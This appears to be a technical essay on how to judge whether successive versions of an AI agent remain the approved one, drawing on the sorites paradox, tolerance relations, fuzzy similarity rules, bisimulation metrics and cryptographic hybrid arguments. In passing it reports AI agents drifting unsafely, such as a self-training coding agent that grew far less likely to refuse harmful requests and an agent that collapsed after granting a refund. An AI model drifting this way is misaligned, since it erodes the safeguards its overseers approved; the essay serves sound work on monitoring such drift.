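With a threshold of 3 points in both respects, A matches B, B matches C, C matches D, and D matches A. But A and C don't match, because they are 4 points apart in refusals, and B and D don't match, because they are 4 points apart in coding. No single overall score with a fixed threshold could explain these verdicts. If one could, the version with the lowest score would have two matches, both above it by no more than the threshold. Those two would then be within the threshold of each other, so they would also match. But in this table, the two versions that match any given version never match each other.

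A match with one version is also less informative as the number of respects grows. On one scale, v10 can match at most two versions that don't match each other, one above it and one below. With two respects it can match four, each 3 points higher or lower in refusals and 3 points higher or lower in coding. With ten respects it can match 1,024. Two versions that both match v10 may therefore have moved away from it in different directions. A reviewer who combines the scores into one will miss this, because a fall in refusals can cancel out a rise in coding.

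### Joining everything that a chain of matches connects

Overlapping blocks are awkward for anyone who needs a definite answer. A company that keeps a register of approved versions, for instance, has to decide whether the version now running counts as the one it approved, and knowing that the two overlap doesn't settle this. So people look for an equivalence relation that stays as close to the matches as possible.

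The simplest candidate is the *transitive closure*, which links any two versions joined by some chain of matches. It is the smallest equivalence relation that includes every match. In the example chain it puts all 21 versions in one class, so it keeps all 57 matching pairs but also joins the other 153, including v0 and v20. De Clercq and Horsten (2005) write in *Closer* that this approach "underwrites sorites reasoning". Applied to colours that look the same, it merges orange with yellow and, in the end, all colours into one.

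Philosophers have still found uses for the transitive closure. According to De Clercq and Horsten, Paul Grice was probably the first to apply it to a philosophical problem, in a 1941 paper on personal identity, and Derek Parfit later built his account of psychological continuity from overlapping chains. The closure also works well when a sequence has real gaps. If an agent behaves steadily for sixty rounds and then collapses, no version before the collapse matches any version after it, so the closure sorts the versions into two classes. But a single mistaken match across the gap would merge the two classes.

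The closure also discards the length of a chain. Arbib measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of matches needed to get from one to the other. By this measure, v0 and v3 are one match apart and v0 and v20 are seven apart, so a record that included these distances would distinguish the two cases.

### The closest equivalence relation

In a 1986 paper and in *Identity and Discrimination*, Williamson describes two fallback positions for someone who proposes that two things are the same if and only if they match, and then discovers that matching isn't transitive. One keeps matching as sufficient for sameness, which leads to the transitive closure. The other keeps it as necessary, so no class may contain two versions that fail to match. Williamson then requires a partition that separates as few matching pairs as it can, in the sense that no separated pair could be reunited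 without either joining a non-matching pair or separating another matching pair.

In the example chain, a class in which every pair matches holds at most four versions. A partition into such classes therefore keeps the most matches when it has five classes of four and one version on its own. Each class of four keeps 6 matches, so such a partition keeps 30 matches and cuts 27. The version on its own can be v0, v4, v8, v12, v16 or v20, so there are six such partitions. If it is v20, the classes of four are v0–v3, v4–v7, v8–v11, v12–v15 and v16–v19.

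De Clercq and Horsten argue that there is a third fallback. Matching might be a good guide to sameness even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The closest equivalence relation may then both separate some pairs that match and join some that don't. They count each such pair as one mistake and look for the equivalence relation with the fewest mistakes. In a small example with five objects and six matching pairs, the closure has four mistakes, the best partition that only separates matching pairs has three, and a partition that does both has two. They also show that this advantage can be arbitrarily large.

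In the chain it is modest:

| Way of sorting the 21 versions | Classes | Matches cut | False pairs joined | Mistakes | Equally good ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive closure | 1 | 0 | 153 | 153 | 1 |
| Best partition that only cuts | 6 | 27 | 0 | 27 | 6 |
| Best partition that may cut and join | 4 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

The partition with 24 mistakes has three classes of five versions and one of six. It might put v0–v4 together, although v0 and v4 are 4 points apart. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. De Clercq and Horsten count both kinds of mistake equally, which seems reasonable for a theory of colour or of biological species. A reviewer of harmful behaviour may well think a false join, which treats two different versions as the same, is worse than a cut, which leads to an unnecessary retest. If a false join counts as more than three times as bad as a cut, the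 best partition of this chain has no false joins.

Counting mistakes can also be impractical. De Clercq and Horsten point out that finding the partition with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They call it "unthinkable" that people solve this problem when they look for a criterion of identity. The task is easy when the versions lie on one scale, because only runs of consecutive versions need considering. The difficulty arises when versions differ in several respects and can't be put in a single order.

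### Choosing among equally good partitions

Of the three approaches, only the transitive closure always gives a unique partition, but it is the least useful. With the other two, someone has to choose among partitions that classify particular versions differently. For example, v4 shares a class with v1 if v0 is on its own, but not if v4 is on its own. Both partitions separate v4 from v5, and both are based on the same refusal rates.

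Williamson considers a "Minimality Constraint", which selects the partitions with the fewest classes. Suppose the chain is divided into nine classes of one, four, one, four and so on. No two of them could merge without joining a non-matching pair, so this partition meets Williamson's basic requirement, but it keeps only 24 matches. The constraint excludes it because six classes are enough. At least 56 partitions remain, since the sizes of the six classes can vary, for example four, four, three, three, three and four. Williamson doubted that counting mistakes would help much more, because the source of the trouble is symmetrical: two things match a third but not each other. In this chain, counting mistakes does help by reducing the 56 partitions to six, but it can't single one out.

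De Clercq and Horsten suggest another tie-breaker for a growing collection, which they call conservativeness: adding new items should not require reclassifying old ones. This suits an agent that keeps producing new versions. If the reviewer fills classes of four in order from v0, then v20 starts a new class and v21, at 74%, can join it. All earlier versions stay where they were, and the partition is still one of the best that only cut matches. If she had left v0 on its own instead, v21 would have to start a seventh class, and she could save another match only by moving old versions. The rule settles the choice, but the result depends on where the record happens to begin. If the log had started at v1, every boundary would have moved by one version.

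One could also decline to choose among the best partitions. Williamson discusses the view that exactly one of them is correct, although we may never know which, and the view that there is no fact of the matter. On the second view, two versions are definitely the same if all the best partitions put them together, definitely different if none does, and otherwise indeterminate. For the six partitions that only cut, this makes 15 pairs definitely the same, 30 indeterminate and 165 definitely different. All six put v1, v2 and v3 together, but v0 is not definitely the same as any other version. Twelve matching pairs, such as v3 and v5, are classed as definitely different. For the four partitions that may both cut and join, much less is indeterminate, because only v5, v10 and v15 change class from one partition to another.

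Since the agent lost one point at every step, the partitions are best understood as conventions for keeping records.

De Clercq and Horsten also propose replacing yes-or-no matches with a form of graded similarity, in which weights between 0 and 1 express confidence in each match. If the weight is 0.64, joining the pair adds 0.36 to the total error. They expect ties to almost disappear, because two partitions are very unlikely to have exactly the same total. That is plausible for messy real data, but it doesn't work for the example chain if the weights depend only on how far apart two versions are. Reversing the chain then leaves every weight unchanged, so any best partition that isn't symmetrical ties with its mirror image.

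### Sorting values into bins

Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same choice when they simplify how an agent represents its environment. The agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. There are usually too many states to learn about one by one, so researchers use a *state abstraction*, a function that assigns each state to a group. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that any such function produces an equivalence relation, in which two states are equivalent when they share a group.

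Bisimulation is the classic exact rule for grouping states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as an equivalence relation under which, for every action, two equivalent states give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. Two states that differ by a thousandth in one reward are therefore not equivalent.

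A looser rule lets two states share a group if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. This rule is a tolerance with one respect per action, and it isn't transitive. Sorting the states into the fewest groups, with every pair in a group within tolerance, then means covering a graph with the fewest cliques (sets whose members are all linked to each other), which is NP-hard.

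*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by David Abel and three colleagues, avoided that problem by allowing only groupings that are transitive from the start. The method divides the range of Q-values into bins of width d and groups two states if their Q-values fall into the same bin for every action. Being in the same bin is an equivalence relation that a computer can check quickly. Acting on the grouped states stays close to optimal, with a loss that depends on d.

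Binning produces more groups, and Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), bounds the increase. If a group's Q-values for a given action all lie within an interval of length ε, and the bins also have width ε, at most one bin boundary can fall inside that interval, so the action splits the group into at most two parts. With |A| actions, the group splits into at most 2^|A| parts, which is 16 for four actions and 1,024 for ten. In his summary of the 2018 paper, Abel warns that its experiments used very simple environments and support no substantial conclusions except that the method sometimes helps.

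Sorting the example chain's refusal rates into bins of 92–95%, 88–91% and so on reproduces the partition that fills classes of four from v0, with its 30 matches. Bins of 94–97%, 90–93% and so on keep only 28. As a record, bins have an advantage over neighbour-by-neighbour verdicts, because their labels show that v20 is five bins below v0. But the first set of bins separates v3 from v4, which differ by one point, and groups v0 with v3, which differ by three. Treating neighbouring bins as the same would bring intransitivity back, as it did for Halpern's coffee-tasting robot.

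Noise makes the boundary problem worse. With 1,000 prompts and a boundary at 91.5%, v4, whose true rate is 91%, will score in v0's bin about 30% of the time, so its label may change between runs even though the agent hasn't changed. Later work has looked for less rigid groupings. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* describes a progression from bisimulation, which has exact conditions and all-or-nothing classes, to "soft" abstractions.

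### When the groups have to survive learning

A grouping that works for today's decisions may fail once the agent learns something new. In *Generalized Residual Closure*, a theoretical paper on continual learning, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group an agent's detailed histories by how the agent would respond to them in future. This grouping requires an exact equivalence, and they warn that "a tolerance discrepancy is not automatically a transitive equivalence relation". Their groups contain states of one fixed learner, not different versions of it, so the theory doesn't directly determine when two versions are the same. It does apply to memory consolidation, since all the histories that end up as the same note form a group.

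Li and colleagues require that a compressed memory support the right updates as well as the right answers. Compressing and then updating must give the same result as updating and then compressing. Suppose an agent reduces two customers' records to the same note, "wants deliveries on weekdays", but one of them had added that this applies only until she moves house in June. Until then, the note gives the right answer for both customers. In June, one preference should change and the other should not, and no rule that uses only the note and the date can get both right.

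A test that compares the agent's answers just before and just after consolidation could therefore show a perfect match even when information has been lost. The two versions match at first but stop matching after the same update, which violates the condition that Arbib's 1-tolerance automata satisfy. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how often real agents lose information this way. A reviewer can check for this loss by keeping a copy from before the consolidation, giving both versions the same new information, and comparing their answers again.

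## Recording similarity by degrees

With a threshold of 3 points, a yes-or-no record gives v0 and v1 the same entry as v0 and v3, although the second gap is three times as large. It also gives v0 and v4 the same entry as v0 and v20. Recording the distance between two versions distinguishes these cases. Distances also follow a rule that partly replaces transitivity.

### Distances and similarity scores

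A *metric* assigns each pair of items a distance d, which is a number of at least zero, and meets four conditions:

- d(a, a) = 0.
- d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), the "triangle inequality".
- Two different items are never at distance zero.

Unlike a metric, a *pseudometric* allows different items to be at distance zero from each other. The gap in refusal rate is a pseudometric on versions of an agent, because two versions can refuse equally often and still write very different code. The triangle inequality provides a weaker form of transitivity, which means that if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a can't be very far from c.

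Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, in which things belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1, approached the same idea from the other side. Zadeh (1971), in *Similarity relations and fuzzy orderings*, turned the equivalence relation into a matter of degree. Each pair gets a similarity E from 0 to 1. Everything has similarity 1 to itself, and the order of the pair makes no difference. In the general form that later authors use, transitivity becomes a lower bound:

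E(a, c) ≥ T(E(a, b), E(b, c))

T is a rule for combining two scores into one. It must be a *t-norm*, which means the order and grouping of the scores don't matter, raising a score never lowers the result, and combining any score with 1 leaves it unchanged. Zadeh used the minimum. Recasens describes two other common choices in *A Small Course on Indistinguishability Operators*, and each of the three corresponds to a kind of distance.

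| Rule | T(x, y) | Corresponding distance | Lowest endpoint score allowed after 20 steps at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of x and y | 1 − E is an *ultrametric*: d(a, c) is at most the larger of d(a, b) and d(b, c) | 0.99 |
| Product | x × y | −ln E obeys the triangle inequality | 0.818 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 1 − E obeys the triangle inequality | 0.80 |

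The Łukasiewicz rule is the triangle inequality in another notation. Substituting 1 − E for each distance gives 1 − E(a, c) ≤ 2 − E(a, b) − E(b, c), which rearranges to E(a, c) ≥ E(a, b) + E(b, c) − 1.

The similarity of two versions can be measured as 1 minus the difference in their refusal rates. Neighbours in the example chain then score 0.99, and v0 and v20 score 0.80. For v0 and v20, the minimum rule would require at least 0.99, and the product rule at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. Only the Łukasiewicz rule holds. It requires at least 0.80, and the pair scores exactly that because every step moves the refusal rate in the same direction. The product rule already fails narrowly at v2, since it requires 0.9801 for v0 and v2, which score 0.98.

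That doesn't make the Łukasiewicz rule right for agents in general, because the result depends on the score. Suppose the reviewer compares the shares of harmful requests that two versions *answer*, and divides the smaller share by the larger. Recasens gives this ratio as the standard similarity for the product rule. v0 answers 5% and v1 answers 6%, so they score 0.83. v19 and v20 answer 24% and 25%, so they score 0.96. Multiplying all twenty neighbour scores gives

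5/6 × 6/7 × ... × 24/25 = 5/25 = 0.20

which is exactly the score of v0 and v20. The product rule now fits perfectly. The Łukasiewicz rule still holds, but it is useless here, because the twenty shortfalls from 1 add up to about 1.5 and the lower bound is therefore zero. So the same two versions of the same agent are 0.80 similar on one reasonable score and 0.20 similar on another.

### Why the minimum rule brings the sorites back

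No rescoring of this kind can fix the minimum rule. Because v1 lies between v0 and v2, any sensible score should rate v0 as less similar to v2 than to v1. The minimum rule rules this out whenever the steps from v0 to v1 and from v1 to v2 have equal scores.

Recasens gives the general reason. A similarity relation obeys the minimum rule if and only if, for every threshold, "at least this similar" is an equivalence relation. With a threshold of 0.99, v0 is similar enough to v1, v1 to v2, and so on, so transitivity makes v0 similar enough to v20. The reviewer has replaced yes-or-no verdicts with numbers but still faces a sorites at every threshold. If she raised the scores in her record just enough to satisfy the rule, all 210 pairs would score 0.99.

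The resulting groups are the same as those from "single linkage", a method of cluster analysis that merges two groups as soon as one member of each is similar enough to the other. This amounts to taking the transitive closure again at each threshold. The minimum rule suits data that form a tree, and Recasens notes its wide use in taxonomy. In a simple family tree of species, two species of the same genus are equally distant from any species of another genus, so no species lies between two others. When an agent changes gradually, however, its intermediate versions lie between earlier and later ones.

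### When measured scores break the rule

Recording degrees instead of verdicts doesn't remove the noise. If the reviewer runs 1,000 fresh prompts on each version, the similarity between v0 and an unchanged copy will be about 0.992 on average, while the similarity between v0 and v1 will be about 0.988.

If she measures one refusal rate per version and calculates all 210 scores from those 21 numbers, the scores will satisfy the Łukasiewicz rule even if the measurements are noisy. Scores from separate comparisons may break the rule, and so may a judge's ratings of how alike two versions seem. For example, a judge who rates a and b as 0.9 similar, b and c as 0.5, and a and c as 0.3 breaks the rule, which requires at least 0.4 for a and c.

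There are two ways to repair such a record, and Recasens applies both to an example that contains these three scores. One is the graded version of the transitive closure, which raises scores by as little as possible. It raises the score for a and c to 0.4 under the Łukasiewicz rule, 0.45 under the product rule and 0.5 under the minimum rule.

The other method lowers scores by comparing how similar two items are to every item in the record and subtracting the largest difference from 1. Since c is 0.3 similar to a but 0.5 similar to b, the score for a and b falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The score for b and c falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the score for a and c stays at 0.3. This is a graded version of Goodman's idea that a third item can distinguish two items that match each other.

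A reviewer worried about drift has reason to prefer the repair that lowers scores, because the closure can only make versions look more alike than they did in testing. Either way, she should keep the original ratings, since a broken rule may mean the judge was inconsistent.

### Can two different versions be fully similar?

In 2003, a dispute in the journal *Fuzzy Sets and Systems* concerned whether any of these rules deals with Poincaré's paradox. De Cock and Kerre (2003), in *On (un)suitable fuzzy relations to model approximate equality*, argued that none does. Their objection to the minimum rule uses ages. The ages 20 and 22 are more alike than 20 and 24, and so are 22 and 24, but the minimum rule doesn't allow both comparisons to hold.

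Their main objection applies to every t-norm. They argue that men who are 1.50 m and 1.51 m tall are surely approximately equal in height to degree 1, and so are men of 1.51 m and 1.52 m. Since every t-norm combines 1 and 1 into 1, men of 1.50 m and 1.52 m are also approximately equal in height to degree 1. Repeating the argument gives the same result for all men.

The example chain has the same problem if the reviewer gives a similarity of 1 to any two versions within one point of each other and deducts 0.01 for each further point. Neighbours then score 1, and v0 and v20 score 0.81. But all three rules require v0 and v20 to score 1, because each of the twenty steps between them scores 1.

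Rounding can have the same effect. De Cock and Kerre score fairy-tale characters for similarity in beauty. Snow White and the prince score 0.8, the prince and Little Red Riding Hood 0.7, and Snow White and Little Red Riding Hood 0.5, the lowest score the Łukasiewicz rule allows here. They then apply a function that pushes high scores up and low scores down. The two higher scores become 1 and the third stays at 0.5, so no t-norm fits the three scores any more. A reviewer who rounds 0.99 up to 1 makes the same change to her record.

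De Cock and Kerre instead propose "resemblance relations". These keep the conditions that everything is fully similar to itself and that order doesn't matter, but replace transitivity with the requirement that if a and b are at least as close in distance as c and d, they must be at least as similar.

The journal published several invited replies, including Bodenhofer's *A Note on Approximate Equality versus the Poincaré Paradox* (2003). According to a review of the exchange, he was concerned that "approximate equality" is a vague notion. Klawonn, in *Should fuzzy equality and similarity satisfy transitivity?* (2003), doubted the arguments for making everything fully similar to itself. Boixader showed that, under some extra assumptions, resemblance relations are fuzzy equivalence relations or very close to them. In the chain, for example, the score without a one-point allowance obeys the Łukasiewicz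 rule, and adding the allowance never changes the score by more than 0.01.

Klawonn also pointed out that every relation in which things are fully similar to themselves and order doesn't matter counts as a resemblance relation. If the distance between any two different items is defined as 2 minus their similarity, all these distances lie between 1 and 2, so a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route, and closer pairs are always more similar. The requirement therefore excludes no such relation unless the distance is defined independently of similarity. In their rejoinder, *Why fuzzy T-equivalence relations do not resolve the Poincaré paradox* (2003), De Cock and Kerre explained more fully what they meant by approximate equality and added more carefully chosen arguments.

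Gerla (2008), in *Approximate Similarities and Poincaré Paradox*, accepted that fuzzy equivalence relations don't capture approximate similarity, but argued that the deductive methods of fuzzy logic can handle it. Běhounek, in *Precompact Fuzzy Indistinguishability Relations*, still lists eliminating Poincaré's paradox among the advantages of fuzzy equivalence relations.

The Łukasiewicz rule works if a score of 1 means no difference at all, so that neighbours in the chain score 0.99. If a score of 1 means no noticeable difference, the paradox returns whichever rule the reviewer chooses. She can avoid the problem by recording the distance itself, which doesn't depend on what counts as full similarity.

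### A sorites about identity

The heap argument moves from one grain to the next with an "if ... then". Another version of the sorites uses identity, through the principle that logicians call the *substitution of identicals*: if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. For an agent it runs as follows:

- v0 is the agent that the regulator approved.
- v0 is the same agent as v1, so v1 is the agent that the regulator approved.
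- v1 is the same agent as v2, so v2 is the agent that the regulator approved, and so on.
- Therefore v20 is the agent that the regulator approved.

Saario (2020), in *Almost Identical with Itself*, shows how closely this is related to the heap. If v0 is v1, then for any property F, "if v0 has F, v1 has F" follows by substitution, and a series of such conditionals is all that the heap argument needs. This suggests that the two paradoxes should have the same solution. The philosopher Graham Priest accordingly treats identity as a matter of degree, equal to 1 minus a distance. (Whether identity can really come in degrees is itself in dispute, even among philosophers who accept degrees of truth.)

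Saario applies Priest's theory to the ship of Theseus, in which workers replace 1,000 planks one by one. He measures the distance between two stages of the ship by the share of planks replaced between them. Each claim that the ship is the same after one replacement is then true to degree 0.999, but the degree of truth falls by 0.001 with each step of the argument, so the claim that the first ship is the same as the last is true to degree 0.

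Priest calls this kind of inference "locally valid". For any degree of truth below 1 that someone wants the conclusion to have, some degree of truth in the premises guarantees it. The required degree rises with the length of the argument. Guaranteeing 0.9 after one step requires the premise that the neighbours are identical to be true to degree 0.9, while guaranteeing it after twenty steps requires 0.995 for each premise. On Priest's account, people fall for the sorites because they assume that inferences that are reliable over short distances are also reliable over long ones.

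Jack Copeland locates the mistake in reusing a premise. Classical logic lets a reasoner use the same premise any number of times without any loss of truth, but in Łukasiewicz's logic every use loses some. Saario objects that this explanation works only if all the steps come from one general premise, such as "each ship is the same as the next". The paradox remains if we write out 1,000 separate premises and use each only once.

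Saario also finds a gap in Priest's theory. Substitution works only for properties that Priest calls "smooth", whose degree of truth never changes by more than the distance between the two items. Sharp properties do not meet this condition. Suppose v5 refuses 90% of harmful requests, v6 refuses 89%, and the regulator requires at least 90%. Then v5 complies and v6 does not, although they are the same agent to degree 0.99. It does not follow from "v5 complies" and "v6 is almost the same agent" that v6 almost complies.

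The theory also does not settle which distance to use. Saario admits that he chose the share of planks only as an illustration. If we measured the agent in the same way, by its position in the chain, neighbouring versions would be the same agent to degree 0.95, and v0 and v20 to degree 0. If we used refusal rates instead, the degrees would be 0.99 and 0.80.

He suggests starting from the properties instead and choosing the distance to fit them. A theorem by Llorenç Valverde makes this possible. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, every fuzzy equivalence relation comes from some set of graded properties, and the similarity of two items is 1 minus their difference on the property where they differ most. Every property in the set is then smooth by construction. But someone still has to decide which properties matter, and including a sharp one creates a sharp boundary between two neighbouring versions.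 If the set includes "refuses at least 90%", for example, v5 and v6 have similarity 0.

### Distance between decision processes

Refusal rates describe what an agent does now. Two versions may behave alike today but lead to different situations tomorrow, and *bisimulation metrics* take account of both. They apply to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning, in which each action in a state brings a reward and a set of probabilities for the next state. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the all-or-nothing rule of exact bisimulation with a distance, under which two equivalent states stay close if someone slightly changes their rewards or probabilities. In a common form, the distance between states s and t is

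d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

R is the reward for action a, and P gives the probabilities of the next states. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. W is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution over next states into the other. W measures that distance using d, so d appears on both sides of the formula. A computer can solve it by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

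Suppose one state stands for v0 at work and another for v1. In each round the agent receives a harmful request, and its average reward is its refusal rate, 0.95 or 0.94. There is only one action, and each state always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9,

d = |0.95 − 0.94| + 0.9 × d

The repeated calculation gives 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on, approaching 0.1. The same formula gives 2.0 for v0 and v20. These distances limit how much total discounted reward can differ between versions. Here v0 earns 9.5 and v1 earns 9.4, and the difference of 0.1 equals their distance.

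A second pair of versions differs in a way that tests of present behaviour miss. Each version earns a reward of 1 per round until it breaks down, and 0 from then on. One has a 1% chance of breaking down each round and the other has a 2% chance. While both are working, they behave identically, so a test of refusals would put them at distance zero. The bisimulation distance between their working states is about 0.70, seven times the distance between v0 and v1.

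The choice of γ can reverse such comparisons. Consider an agent that works perfectly for 60 rounds and then earns nothing, much like the customer-service agent that collapsed after granting a refund. With γ = 0.9, its distance from an agent that never collapses is only 0.018, less than a fifth of the distance between v0 and v1. With γ = 0.999, the first distance is about 942 and the second is 10. A reviewer worried about late failures therefore needs a discount close to 1 or a different measure. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) is about bisimulation metrics without a discount.

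Ferns and her colleagues designed these metrics mainly to shrink large planning problems by merging similar states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended them to processes with infinitely many states, including continuous ones. To compare two versions of an agent, one can treat both as parts of a single large process and measure the distance between their starting states. This requires the rewards and transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a language-model agent that works on open-ended tasks. For such agents, the metrics are more useful for showing what a distance should include than for calculating one.

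### Weight distance and behavioural distance

The easiest distance to calculate between two versions of a neural network is the distance between their weights, but it can differ greatly from any measure of the change in behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 moves them a Euclidean distance of about 9, yet the output stays the same for every input.

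A small change in an agent's weights can also change its behavior a lot. Suppose an agent multiplies a danger score by a weight of 1 and refuses whenever the result is at least 0.5. Lowering the weight to 0.99 makes it answer every request with a score between 0.5 and about 0.505. If half of all requests fall in that range, a change of 0.01 in one weight lowers the refusal rate by 50 percentage points.

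Weight distance also excludes everything outside the network. Shao and colleagues' coding agent was at distance zero from its earlier self by this measure, even after its distilled strategies had made it far less likely to refuse.

Different behavioural distances can also give different results for the same two versions. Suppose the versions score the same on nine behaviours and differ by 0.5 on a tenth. Their similarity is 0.5 if the reviewer takes the minimum across behaviours and 0.95 if the reviewer takes the average. Both methods satisfy the Łukasiewicz rule. Recasens warns that the minimum can be too drastic, since one difference outweighs every agreement, but a reviewer may want that if the tenth behaviour is helping people write malware.

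The mathematical requirements for a distance ensure only that it is consistent. They don't determine whether the reviewer should count refusals, harmful answers, weights or future rewards, so she needs to give a reason for her choice, preferably before she sees the results. If she is concerned about the harm the agent does, she has a good reason to compare the number of harmful requests each version answers.

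## Bounding the total change from the size of the steps

Once a reviewer has chosen a distance, she can use the sizes of the steps to limit the total change. Applying the triangle inequality at each version in turn gives

d(v0, vₙ) ≤ d(v0, v1) + d(v1, v2) + ... + d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)

If none of the n steps is larger than e, the total change is at most n × e. Twenty steps of at most 0.01 can therefore change an agent's refusal rate by at most 0.20, which is how far it falls in the example chain.

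### When the steps add up in full

The total equals the sum of the steps only if no step undoes any part of another. For a single score, this means every change goes in the same direction. When the agent changes in several respects, whether the total equals the sum also depends on how the reviewer measures distance. Suppose each of twenty steps changes a different behaviour by 0.01. The distance between v0 and v20 is 0.20 if the reviewer adds the twenty differences, 0.045 using Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares), and 0.01 using the largest single difference.

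The bound also needs a limit on the true size of each step, which a test that finds no difference doesn't provide. With 1,000 prompts per version, the 90% interval for v0 and v1 included a fall of up to 2.7 points. If all twenty comparisons gave similar intervals, the reviewer could conclude only that the total fall was at most 54 points. That conclusion requires all twenty intervals to be right at once, and correcting for this raises the possible fall to 3.9 points per step and 77 points in total. A direct comparison of v0 and v20, with 1,000 prompts each, gives an upper bound of 22.5 points on the total fall.

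### Steps in random directions

Suppose each step instead raises or lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others. The total change then averages zero. Its typical size, measured by the standard deviation, is e × √n, because the variances of independent steps add. For twenty steps this gives 0.01 × √20, or about 0.045. The chance that all twenty steps move the rate in the same direction is about 1 in 524,000.

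The gap between the two results widens as the chain gets longer. After 365 nightly steps, the typical random change is about 0.19. The additive bound is 3.65, which is useless for a rate that can't change by more than 1.

However, even a slight tendency in one direction eventually outweighs the randomness. If each step has a 60% chance of lowering the rate and a 40% chance of raising it, the rate falls by an average of 0.002 per step. After twenty steps, the expected fall of 0.04 is about the same size as the random variation, so a reviewer could easily miss it. After 365 steps, the expected fall is 0.73, while the random variation is only about 0.19.

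Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because the same training method, data and rewards usually produce all of them. In Shao and colleagues' self-training experiment, for instance, the share of safe responses trended downwards throughout. A reviewer therefore needs evidence, such as a log of signed changes with no consistent direction, before she relies on the √n figure.

### Updates that shrink or magnify earlier errors

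An update acts on whatever agent the earlier updates produced, so an early error can affect everything that follows. Imagine a second copy of the agent that goes through the same updates without any errors. Let d be the distance between the real agent and this error-free copy. Let L be the largest factor by which an error-free update can multiply the distance between two versions, and let e be the largest new error at each step. Then

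next d ≤ L × d + e

If d starts at 0, the bound after n steps is e × (1 + L + L² + ... + Lⁿ⁻¹), which equals e × (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) unless L is 1.

| Steps, with e = 0.01 | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), or 0.1, however many steps follow. With L = 1, it equals the additive bound. With L = 1.1, it passes 1 at step 26, so it no longer constrains a score between 0 and 1.

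A small d means that the agent is close to where it should be by now, which may be far from v0. If the designers want a much better coding agent, even the error-free copy will move a long way from v0.

L also determines which errors matter most. With L = 1.1, an error of 0.01 in the first of twenty steps can contribute 0.061 to the final deviation, because the nineteen later steps magnify it. With L = 0.9, the same error contributes at most 0.0014, and the most recent errors matter most.

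Updates shrink earlier deviations when they pull the agent towards a fixed target. Suppose each retraining closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's refusal rate and 95%. Two versions that start ten points apart will be nine points apart after one retraining, so L is 0.9. The blog post *hybrid argument* (2016) describes a similar effect in a program that learns to imitate an expert. It compares the results when the expert takes over after i actions and after i + 1 actions. The learner's total shortfall is the sum of these differences, and each difference stays small if the expert can recover from any single extra mistake.

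Updates magnify deviations when the agent's output becomes part of its next input. If an agent trains on its own answers, a version that answers borderline requests slightly more often gives its successor more examples of answering them. A mistaken note in memory can lead an agent to misread new records and write more mistaken notes. In the earlier example of two versions that received the same training batch, the gap between them grew from two points to eight, so L was at least 4.

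Nobody knows L for a real agent, but a reviewer can estimate it by giving two slightly different copies the same update and dividing the distance between them afterward by the distance before. This ratio is only a lower limit on L, since another pair may have a higher one. The bound is very sensitive to the estimate, and after twenty steps it is more than six times as large for L = 1.1 as for L = 0.9.

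### Chaining indistinguishable steps in cryptography

Cryptographers regularly prove that two things are indistinguishable by linking them through a chain of small changes. To prove that no efficient program can tell the output of a random-number generator from truly random bits, for example, they define a series of intermediate cases, called hybrids, and show that each is indistinguishable from the next. This *hybrid argument* has the same form as a sorites, but it is valid because cryptographers keep track of the error at each step.

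Barak's *Lecture 4* (2005) defines the indistinguishability of X and Y by a program's advantage, the difference between its probabilities of answering "yes" on X and on Y. If no program up to a given size has an advantage above a between X and Y, or above b between Y and Z, then none has an advantage above a + b between X and Z. Barak calls this transitivity and proves it with the triangle inequality. Reyzin's *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (2019) adds that if the two guarantees cover programs with different running times, the combined guarantee covers only the shorter time.

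The sum stays small because each advantage is "negligible", meaning it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in a *security parameter*. The security parameter is a number, such as key length, that designers can raise to make attacks harder. A polynomial number of negligible advantages still adds up to a negligible total, provided the same negligible bound holds for every step. If each step has an advantage of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, even a billion steps give a total below 10⁻¹⁵.

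Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, warns that this reasoning needs an extra argument when the number of steps grows with the security parameter. Suppose the chain has as many steps as the parameter's value, and only the last step changes anything. Step 50 then makes a difference only when the parameter is exactly 50. Its advantage is zero for every larger value, so it counts as negligible. The same is true of every other fixed step, even though the two ends of the chain are always completely different.

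The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* give the missing argument for the case where each step replaces a sample from one distribution with a sample from another. The argument uses a single program that picks one of the p steps at random and tests it. Its advantage equals the advantage between the two ends divided by p. If no efficient program has more than a negligible advantage, the advantage between the ends is also negligible.

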